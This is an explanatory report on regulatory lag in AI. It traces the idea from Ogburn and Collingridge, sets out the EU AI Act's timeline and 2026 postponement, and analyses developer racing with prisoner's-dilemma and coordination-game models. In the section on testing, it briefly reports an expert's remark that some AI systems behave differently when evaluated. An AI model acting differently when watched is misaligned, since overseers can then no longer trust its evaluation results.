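# Regulatory lag in AI: how late rules contribute to racing and unsafe deployment

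## What regulatory lag is and how it could lead to harm

Regulatory lag is the time between when a technology, or a risk that comes with it, appears and when an enforceable rule applies to it. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, and within months people were using it in schools, law and health care, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The negotiators then hurried to cover the kind of model behind ChatGPT, according to *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025).

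Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many people who worry about AI think regulatory lag lets competition between these companies turn into a race in which they cut safety work and release systems too soon.

Racing means developing or releasing faster than a developer would choose if its rivals also had to hold back. Suppose two companies each want to test a new model for three months, but one hears that the other will release in five weeks and cuts its own testing to four. If both would have preferred a rule holding everyone to three months, they are racing. A company that never wanted to test for more than four weeks is not racing, though it may be careless.

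Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company or by releasing it to customers. A deployment is unsafe if the tests or safeguards needed for the known risks are not yet in place. Suppose a company's last model could help an amateur break into computer networks. If the company deploys its next model before anyone has checked for the same ability, the deployment is unsafe even if nothing goes wrong. The definition does not cover harm that nobody could have foreseen.

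### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn gave the classic account of this idea in 1922 and called it cultural lag. He argued that machines and other material things tend to change first, and that the customs and laws by which people adjust to them follow, sometimes decades later. He did not think this was a universal law, and he tested it at length on one case, industrial accidents in the United States.

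When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. As powered machinery spread, from about 1840, the courts developed defences that protected employers from most of these suits. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, that he had been careless himself, or that a fellow worker was to blame. Ogburn judged that the country needed compensation laws, which pay injured workers without a lawsuit, by some point between 1850 and 1870. No state had one in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 did by 1921. He put the lag at about half a century. By applying later accident rates to earlier census figures, he estimated that some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

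Germany and Austria had passed such laws in the 1880s, so machinery alone did not determine how long the delay lasted. Ogburn also noted that the American rate of fatal accidents was nearly twice the German rate. He thought the late laws were probably an important reason, but did not attribute the whole difference to them.

The weak point in Ogburn's half-century figure is its starting date, because deciding when a law should have taken effect, unlike finding out when it did, requires judgement. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of Ogburn's hypothesis, records that critics attacked the hypothesis as subjective, but that it kept its appeal because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. Any figure for the regulatory lag in AI has the same problem, because it depends on whether the lag is measured from the first research paper, the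 first product or the first injury.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained why even a capable government would struggle to close the gap. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once they do, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite this dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns ways out of it. Since nobody can foresee every effect, Collingridge wanted societies to favour technologies whose mistakes they can correct. That means keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly by that standard, because a handful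 of companies build it in enormous data centres.

His dilemma also divides the lag into a period when nobody knows enough to write a sensible rule and a later period when people know enough but there is still no rule. It is fair to blame lawmakers only for the later period.

The tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it is now called the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Allenby (2011), in *Governance and Technology Systems*, expected attempts to slow technology down to fail because cultures that block a technology eventually fall under the power of those that embrace it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, added that legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything,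 getting slower while technology speeds up.

Marchant's evidence is better on technology than on law. He had measurements of technological change, such as a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of DNA sequencing over a decade, but his evidence on law was largely anecdotes and complaints from experts in many fields. He acknowledged that scholars dispute how far American rulemaking has slowed.

He also accepted that waiting is sometimes right. In 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology, because nobody yet knew where it was heading or what its risks were, and a premature rule can lock in an inferior design. American judges and juries had once ruled on the safety of silicone breast implants without waiting for adequate data. Karanai Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* therefore uses the term "pacing problem" only for excessive delay, and treats some delay as planned and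 useful. The philosopher Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' essay collection, considered a compromise in which the law ignores most research until a product is nearly ready. He worried that by then other systems may depend on the design so heavily that no rule can change it.

### AI is not lawless

Existing law can apply to a new technology even when some rules lag behind it. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, pointed out that most new technologies require little legal change, since killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, also criticised the popular image of law and technology as runners in a race. This image treats each as a single thing with a measurable position. In practice, one branch of law may fit a new product on the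 day of its release while another does not fit at all, so it makes more sense to ask about the lag for a particular risk than for AI as a whole.

Several older bodies of law already apply to AI. People injured by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence, whether or not AI was involved. Consumer protection law forbids sellers of AI from deceiving their customers, product safety law covers machines that contain AI, and data law covers the personal information that developers collect. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns soon after its release. There was almost no regulatory lag for that risk because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue, predated ChatGPT.

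Courts can also extend old rules to new facts without waiting for a legislature. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex, an early text-messaging machine, took effect. Telex messages were written like letters but arrived instantly like telephone calls, and different rules applied to letters and calls. The court chose the telephone rule. Bennett Moses described the courts as the default forum for new technology because a judge cannot turn a case away when the law is unclear. But courts are slow, and they usually act only after something has gone wrong and somebody has sued.

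When people say that AI is unregulated, they may mean that a rule is missing, outdated or unenforced, and each problem needs a different solution.

A rule is missing when nothing binding covers the conduct. Currie and colleagues give the example of software that claims to read people's emotions. When they wrote, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission shared responsibility, with gaps between them.

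An outdated rule remains in force even though it no longer fits the facts. In 1958 the US Congress banned every food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals would fail the test at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not change the statute until 1996. Marchant uses the case to show how slowly law adapts. It also shows that lag can restrict companies too much, as well as too little.

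A rule is unenforced when it applies and makes sense but nobody makes companies obey it in time to matter. Copying music without permission was illegal before the internet and stayed illegal afterwards, but digital copying made the law very hard to enforce. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals court noted in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, and the software in question was obsolete by 2001. Many AI regulators have a similar problem because they lack the technical skill to examine models whose inner workings are opaque. A new statute helps much less with an unenforced rule than with a missing one, because regulators are short of staff, expertise and access.

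### The claim in four links

The argument that late rules lead to unsafe AI runs like this:

1. Common rules, meaning requirements that bind every competing developer at once, come late.
2. Without common rules, competition between developers becomes a race.
3. Developers in a race cut safety work and deploy too early.
4. Those deployments harm people.

Supporting the first link requires knowing when people understood a risk and when an enforceable rule first applied to it. It also helps to have some sign that an earlier rule was feasible, for example that a country managed to adopt one, as Germany did with accident compensation.

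It is harder to show that developers are racing than that they are competing, because racing depends on what a developer would have done if its rivals had held back. Speed alone is weak evidence, since customers and investors reward it anyway. Better evidence includes release dates moved earlier after a rival's announcement, internal messages, and developers moving more slowly in markets where they all face the same rule. Game-theoretic models can show when rational companies would race, but not whether real companies are racing.

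There are still reasons to expect late rules to contribute to racing. The first developer to arrive gets the reward, while other people bear part of the danger its speed creates (a hazard externality). A legal vacuum can also reward haste. Karanai Margan describes companies that follow Uber's model, entering a market where the law is unclear or hostile and growing until they are too big to ban.

To tell whether a developer cut safety work under pressure, researchers can use records of how long testing before release took, who did it, and what they skipped, and compare them with the same developer's practice under less pressure. A shorter test period is not enough to show a cut, because better tools can run the same checks in less time. Showing that harm resulted requires an actual injury and a good reason to think that the skipped test or absent safeguard would have prevented it. No such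 record can exist for a catastrophe that has not happened, so the case has to rest on near misses and expert judgement.

All four links have to hold for harm to occur this way. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This estimate is crude because the links are matters of degree, but it is a useful check on an argument that sounds convincing at every step. Harm can also come by other routes, so the remaining 59% is not the chance of safety.

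One of those routes is lag without a race, as in Ogburn's factories. Employers could leave machines dangerous because the law let them leave most of the cost of injuries with the workers. Competition on price may well have played a part, but employers did not need to be racing anyone to market. Campaigns to prevent accidents began at almost the same time as the compensation laws, and in a group of iron and steel plants the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn did not credit the laws alone. If AI is like this, a developer with no rivals would also deploy unsafely, and making it pay for harm would do more good than persuading competitors to slow down together.

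A race can also happen despite rules. Companies may obey a rule but compete just as hard on whatever it doesn't cover, or they may treat fines as a business expense. A national law also applies only within that country, and a government that shares Allenby's view of what happens to cultures that block technology has a motive not to slow its own companies. Faster lawmaking in one country would then do little to slow the race.

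Some harm comes from plain error. McDonald's had an AI tool that could not interpret customers' orders. Language models produce false statements that sound confident because of flaws in their training data or reasoning, and in medicine or criminal justice such mistakes can hurt people. If a company with no rivals, working under a full set of rules, would have made the same mistake, then late regulation and competition explain little of the failure, and the remedy is better engineering.

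## Why rules for AI arrive late

A new rule usually passes through six stages before it protects anyone, and each stage has its own causes of delay. Officials notice a risk, draft a rule and get a legislature to adopt it. Technical bodies then spell out what counts as compliance, the duties start to apply, and regulators begin to enforce them.

Governments notice AI risks late partly because AI companies hold most of the relevant information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on how openly they describe their models' training data, computing power, capabilities, risks and usage policies. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that the developers of the most capable models often disclosed the least.

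Even outsiders given access to a company cannot always share what they learn. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a frontier developer. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition can therefore keep evidence from lawmakers even when nobody is lobbying them.

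More access would not fully solve the problem, because the tests are weak. In a talk reported in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a measurement expert at the Brookings Institution, argued that the usual evaluation methods come from the physical world, where the thing being tested stays the same. She said that some AI systems behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

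Drafting is slow when people disagree about what the rule should cover. A broader definition of AI covers more kinds of software and gives more industries a reason to object. Those objections continue while legislators consider the rule, as companies lobby and legislators trade one provision for another. In the EU, the European Commission writes the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have to agree on the same text.

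Lawmakers tend to write rules in general terms. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but an engineer needs a test and a pass mark. The EU leaves such details to standards bodies, whose committees work by consensus. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. Without one, it has to guess what a regulator will accept.

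Legislators also delay when a law takes effect so that companies can prepare. Enforcement then depends on staff who understand the technology, and regulators have to recruit them from the same small pool as AI companies.

### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, ten months earlier, but few people outside the field were using such models.

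ChatGPT made the omission obvious. Tekla Emborg's essay *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes how Parliament, Council and Commission spent the final weeks of negotiation in late 2023 fighting over whether to cover the most capable models. Emborg says that companies lobbied to keep these models out of the Act, though she does not document it. The negotiators included them, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

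| Stage | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and Council agree on its content | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain practices apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
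| High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 |
| High-risk duties apply to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 |

The duties on frontier developers began 32 months after the release of ChatGPT, and the AI Office could enforce them only after 44 months. Both lags are two and a half years longer if measured from GPT-3.

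Writing and adopting the Act took 39 months, longer than the 24-month wait originally planned before its rules would apply to most high-risk systems.

### The 2026 postponement

On 19 November 2025, with less than nine months of that waiting period left, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. Parliament and Council agreed, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it moved.

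In the recitals, or opening statements, of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers gave their official reasons for not keeping the rules' 2026 date. Technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would oversee the rules were all late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the date risked an unjustified increase in companies' costs.

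Both companies and member states had complained about the timetable, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The member states, however, were themselves responsible for setting up the national authorities.

Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the postponement because it leaves people unprotected for longer. Employers can keep screening job applicants with systems that nobody has checked against the Act, and the applicants bear any resulting harm.

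The critics have a good point about whom the delay harms, but duties that companies could not interpret and no authority was ready to enforce would not have protected many applicants even if they had taken effect on the old date. The critics' case is stronger for the simpler duties, such as keeping records, which lawmakers also postponed even though companies could probably have met them without a finished standard.

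The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards and other support were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027, and companies that have seen one postponement may count on another.

The postponement also affects which systems will ever have to comply. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies therefore have 16 more months to release exempt systems, and a reason to hurry. The exemption matters less for products that are redesigned often, as AI products are. Systems meant for public authorities must comply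 by August 2030 regardless.

Other parts of the amendment made the law stricter. One bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers general image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

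That ban came quickly because the victims were easy to identify and few people were willing to defend the product. Lawmakers also wrote a test of reasonableness that can apply before any committee has agreed on a technical standard, though this leaves companies somewhat unsure which safeguards are enough.

The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with the power to inspect premises and impose fines. According to the European Union recitals, the Commission should give the office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Parliament and the Council also kept, but simplified, a registration requirement that the Commission had wanted to remove.

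The amendment took about eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. The two are not really comparable, because changing dates is much easier than designing a regulatory system. But the EU can evidently legislate quickly through its ordinary procedure when governments agree and have a deadline, which suggests that disagreement causes much of the usual delay.

### How far AI moves in 16 months

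METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run the models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, time horizons will double about 4.4 times during the 16-month postponement, growing by a factor of about 22. During the 12-month postponement for AI inside regulated products, they will double about 3.3 times, growing by a factor of about 10.

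The best public models in November 2026 had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 22 gives almost 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

The factor of 22 is sensitive to the doubling time. The long-run doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is 196 days, which would reduce the factor to 5.6. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the factor between 16 and 31. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

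Equal multiples in task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this finding is no reason to dismiss a further factor of 22.

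But time horizon measures capability, so a 22-fold rise on these tasks doesn't mean that risk has risen 22-fold. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what they use it for, what safeguards it has and how bad its failures are. A model with a much longer horizon could be safer than its predecessor if its developer has improved the safeguards. But even a single doubling could make a model far more dangerous if it can then break into a computer network from start to finish without help.

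The measure does not carry over neatly to other kinds of work. METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight. A 50% success rate is also far too low for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, some of which needs at least 98%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

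The calculation is also somewhat unfair to the EU. METR tests frontier models, but the EU postponed its duties for uses such as hiring and education, not its duties for general-purpose models. The comparison is still relevant because companies increasingly build hiring and education tools on general-purpose models. A standard that a committee started writing in 2023 may describe a rather different product by the time it applies.

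The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that the gap between what AI can do and how prepared people are to manage it is widening. On one coding benchmark, models went from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in a year. Almost all frontier developers publish capability results, but their reporting on safety and fairness tests is patchy. The number of documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025.

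The 55% rise in incidents is weak evidence of a gap. Many more people used AI in 2025, so the number of incidents per user may have fallen, and the databases depend on people filing reports. Some measures of preparedness also improved, including one from the Index that Zweifel-Keegan highlights: the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%. Preparedness has no unit comparable to the time horizon, so nobody can say how many months behind it is. The evidence on disclosure is more convincing, because developers have stopped publishing the information that people need to write rules.

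### The United States

The US federal government acted sooner than the EU and then reversed itself. On 30 October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies training models with more than a certain amount of computing power to report their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

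A president can issue an executive order quickly because Congress does not have to vote on it, but a new president can cancel it just as quickly. A statute is harder to undo. By December 2026, Congress had not passed one on frontier models, although California had.

Some of this delay is hard to call lag in the ordinary sense, because a government that opposes a rule isn't late in making it. Stanford HAI describes the United States as having moved towards deregulation in 2025, while Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed national AI laws. This report's definition of regulatory lag still includes the time without a US federal rule. But the main cause of that lag since January 2025 has been disagreement about whether to regulate, partly out of fear of losing a race with China, and faster procedures would not resolve that disagreement.

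### Older cases

The US Congress often tightened drug law only after a disaster. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 did not require companies to test medicines for safety, and a bill to replace it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

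The next big change followed thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. When women took it in early pregnancy, it caused severe malformations in around 10,000 babies worldwide before its maker withdrew it in November 1961. Few of those babies were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for reform of the drug industry since 1959, but Congress didn't tighten the law again until October 1962, when it required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

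In both cases the disaster sped up adoption far more than drafting, because a bill or a campaign for one already existed. Congress passed each law less than a year after the disaster, having failed to do so in the years before. Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide because the 1938 law put the burden of proof on the seller instead of listing dangerous ingredients, so it worked even against a drug its drafters knew nothing about.

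Rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, came quickly and without a disaster to prompt them. Scientists first used the technique in the early 1970s, and some soon worried about creating dangerous microbes. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976.

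It helped that the people who understood the risk raised it themselves, and that few laboratories could do the work. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, so it did not need to wait for Congress. But it had no power over private companies that took no federal grants. Frontier AI also has few developers, some of whom warn about the risks themselves, but private investors pay for most of the work, so the NIH's method would be hard to copy. These cases are also famous, so they are a poor guide to how long rules usually take.

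### When waiting makes sense

The history of the AI Act is a good argument for waiting. If the EU had adopted the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no rules for the models that mattered most by 2023. Slow negotiation gave lawmakers time to see what they had missed. But they could have adopted the first version and amended it later, just as they amended its deadlines in 2026.

Whether to wait depends on how much lawmakers would learn, how costly a mistaken rule would be and how much harm would happen in the meantime. Suppose that a rule written now has a probability *p* of aiming at the wrong target, and that such a mistake would cost *C*. If lawmakers wait *T* months, they have a probability *q* of discovering the mistake in time, but they let through harm worth *h* each month. Waiting is then better when

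*p* × *q* × *C* > *h* × *T*

If a mistaken rule would cost €1 billion and *p* and *q* are both one half, waiting 16 months is worth it only when the harm is less than about €16 million a month. The model is crude, and nobody knows the real figures for AI, but it helps to sort the arguments.

*C* is large when a rule is hard to change. The 1958 American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals is still in force, though Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996. The NIH, by contrast, began relaxing its DNA guidelines within three years, once the risks looked smaller than feared. Cautious early rules are much easier to defend if somebody can revise them quickly. For this reason, Verfassungsblog suggested giving the Commission wider power to update the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, though it acknowledged that this would take some decisions away from elected legislators.

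If nobody learns anything in the meantime, *q* is zero and waiting has no benefit. This weakens the case for waiting to regulate frontier AI, since developers are disclosing less than they used to. The EU's postponement is more useful in this respect, because the standards bodies are using the time to finish their work. But lawmakers had already decided what the high-risk duties should be and did not intend the postponement to test whether they were right, so the delay will mostly help companies learn how to comply.

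Harm during the delay may be small when problems are easy to see and reverse. If a shop's chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours, the shop will hear about it and can correct it the same day. Waiting is much harder to justify when the harm could be sudden and permanent, because *h* must then include a small chance of an enormous loss. The same is true when a technology becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it, as Collingridge worried.

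Lawmakers can sometimes regulate a danger before they know exactly what it is, as the drug law of 1938 showed. They could require frontier developers to show that a model is safe before deployment without predicting how it might fail. But they would still need a reliable way to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and Tabassi's criticism of current testing methods suggests that they do not yet have one.

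## Why developers race when no common rule binds them

Until there is a common rule, each developer has to decide how careful to be while its rivals do the same. A hypothetical example with two labs shows how both can end up less careful than either would like.

### A race between two labs

Two labs are trying to build a powerful new system first. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, but a disaster would destroy the prize. Each lab can either finish its safety work or cut corners to go faster.

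If both labs are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 2%. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only one cuts corners, it wins 75% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 10%. It can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 100 = 67.5, and the careful lab can expect 22.5. If both cut corners, the odds are even again, the chance of disaster is 20%, and each can expect 40.

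| A lab's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 49 | 22.5 |
| Lab cuts corners | 67.5 | 40 |

Each lab does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. But when both cut corners, each gets 40 instead of the 49 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is ten times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab has misjudged the odds, and both would gain from a rule that made them both careful.

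A lab gains 18.5 by cutting corners if its rival is careful (67.5 − 49) and 17.5 if its rival cuts corners too (40 − 22.5). If a regulator sets a fine above 18.5 for cutting corners, being careful is the better choice in both cases. Both labs then get 49 and neither pays the fine.

Regulatory lag weakens the fine as a deterrent because the law may not be in force in time. Suppose the fine is 30 and a lab thinks it will apply with probability *p*. The lab then expects to pay 30 × *p*, which exceeds the 18.5 needed to deter it from cutting corners only when *p* is above about 62%. At 55%, both labs cut corners, even though they think the fine will more likely than not apply.

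A bigger fine can make up for some of the delay. With a fine of 60, a 31% chance is enough. But a company can't pay more than it has, and no fine deters a company that is sure it will come too late. A developer releasing a model in 2023 had little to fear from the EU's AI Act, because nobody could enforce its duties for such models until August 2026.

### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

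In this example, a lab loses only the prize if there is a disaster. A disaster could also destroy the lab's existing business or, in the worst case, kill its staff. Suppose each lab suffers an extra loss in any disaster, whichever lab caused it.

| Extra loss | Both careful | Lab cuts corners alone | Lab is careful alone | Both cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 40 |
| 200 | 45 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
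| 300 | 43 | 37.5 | −7.5 | −20 |

At an extra loss of 175, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. With an extra loss of 200, for example, a lab should cut corners if its rival is careful, but be careful if its rival cuts corners. From about 231, care is the best choice whatever the rival does, so with an extra loss of 300 the race ends without any law.

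The answer also depends on how much danger the second careless lab adds. Suppose one careless lab raises the chance of disaster to 20%, and a second does not raise it further. With an extra loss of 100, two careful labs get 47 each and two careless ones get 20 each. A lab that cuts corners alone gets 40, and one that is careful alone gets 0. Each lab now wants to do whatever its rival does, which game theorists call a coordination game, or a stag hunt. A rule is much easier to sustain here, because a lab that trusts its rival to obey has no reason to cheat.

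Researchers disagree about which game describes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon start with a two-player prisoner's dilemma. They find that it becomes a coordination game when the expected harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) likewise suggests that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

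Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Suppose a system is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The first to deploy can expect

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the player that waits while its rival deploys can expect

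−(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a developer deploys or waits, so it cancels. Deploying is better than waiting whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, but it is better than nobody deploying only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If *I* is 10, *π* is 80% and *D* is 100, these thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Raising *D* to 1,000 moves the second threshold to 262.5 but leaves the first at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore deters nobody from deploying and widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

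The extra loss also cancels out in the coordination game above once a lab's rival has cut corners, because the lab then faces a 20% chance of disaster whatever it does. The loss affects the lab's choice only if the rival might be careful. Tan explains his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in much the same way. They study players who can still decide whether to start racing, while he studies players who assume the other side is racing.

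Tan makes the strong assumption that a rival is ready to deploy at the same moment, with the same chance of safety. A lab that knows it is a year ahead can wait a month to run more tests without being overtaken. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let such a leader go back to weighing the downsides properly, at least until its rival gets close.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each lab thinks it is the safest. In Tan's example, a lab puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Deploying first then avoids an expected loss of 10 (a tenth of *D*), which equals the cost of deployment. The lab would therefore deploy a system of almost no commercial value to stop its rival from deploying one.

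Firms may also race when they expect racing to leave them worse off, according to Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, this happens once the market exceeds a critical size. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms race "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers if the race ends in catastrophe, and it gives up its chance of winning.

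In the coordination game, if the extra loss is 300, two careless labs can each expect a payoff of −20. A lab that became careful on its own would get −40, so neither does, although each would get 43 if both were careful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including that of powerful countries. In their view, it raises the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear war more likely, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. The winner may not gain complete dominance over the losers, and cooperation could deliver most of the same benefits. If they are right, governments that race are making a mistake, and better information might change their minds, which it would not do in a true prisoner's dilemma.

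For most harms that companies cause, the prisoner's dilemma seems the better description. Customers and bystanders bear much of the damage from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, for example, so the developer's own extra loss is small. A catastrophe that would also kill the developer's staff is closer to a coordination game, especially if one lab's failure would be enough to cause it. Penalties matter most in the prisoner's dilemma, while labs in a coordination game mainly need a reliable way to see that their rivals are holding back.

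### More rivals, and rivals who know more

Adding competitors usually makes these races more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first AI, which they expect to be enormously powerful. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how cautious to be. Teams move faster with more skill and less caution, and the winner's caution determines the chance that its AI is safe.

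Suppose that caution runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (certain safety), and that the leading team is 0.3 ahead in skill on the same scale. If the second team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, it will take almost any risk to win. The leader can then stay ahead only if its caution is no higher than 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If the second team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own, it will take less risk. The leader can then raise its caution to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues use the term "enmity" for how strongly a team dislikes the prospect of a rival winning.

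Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams are especially dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer in skill, and a lead in skill of only 0.1 over a desperate rival means a 90% chance of disaster.

They also find, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. A leader that knows its lead is small also knows how much caution it has to give up to stay ahead. A team that knows less has less reason to give up safety, because it may already have won or lost the race.

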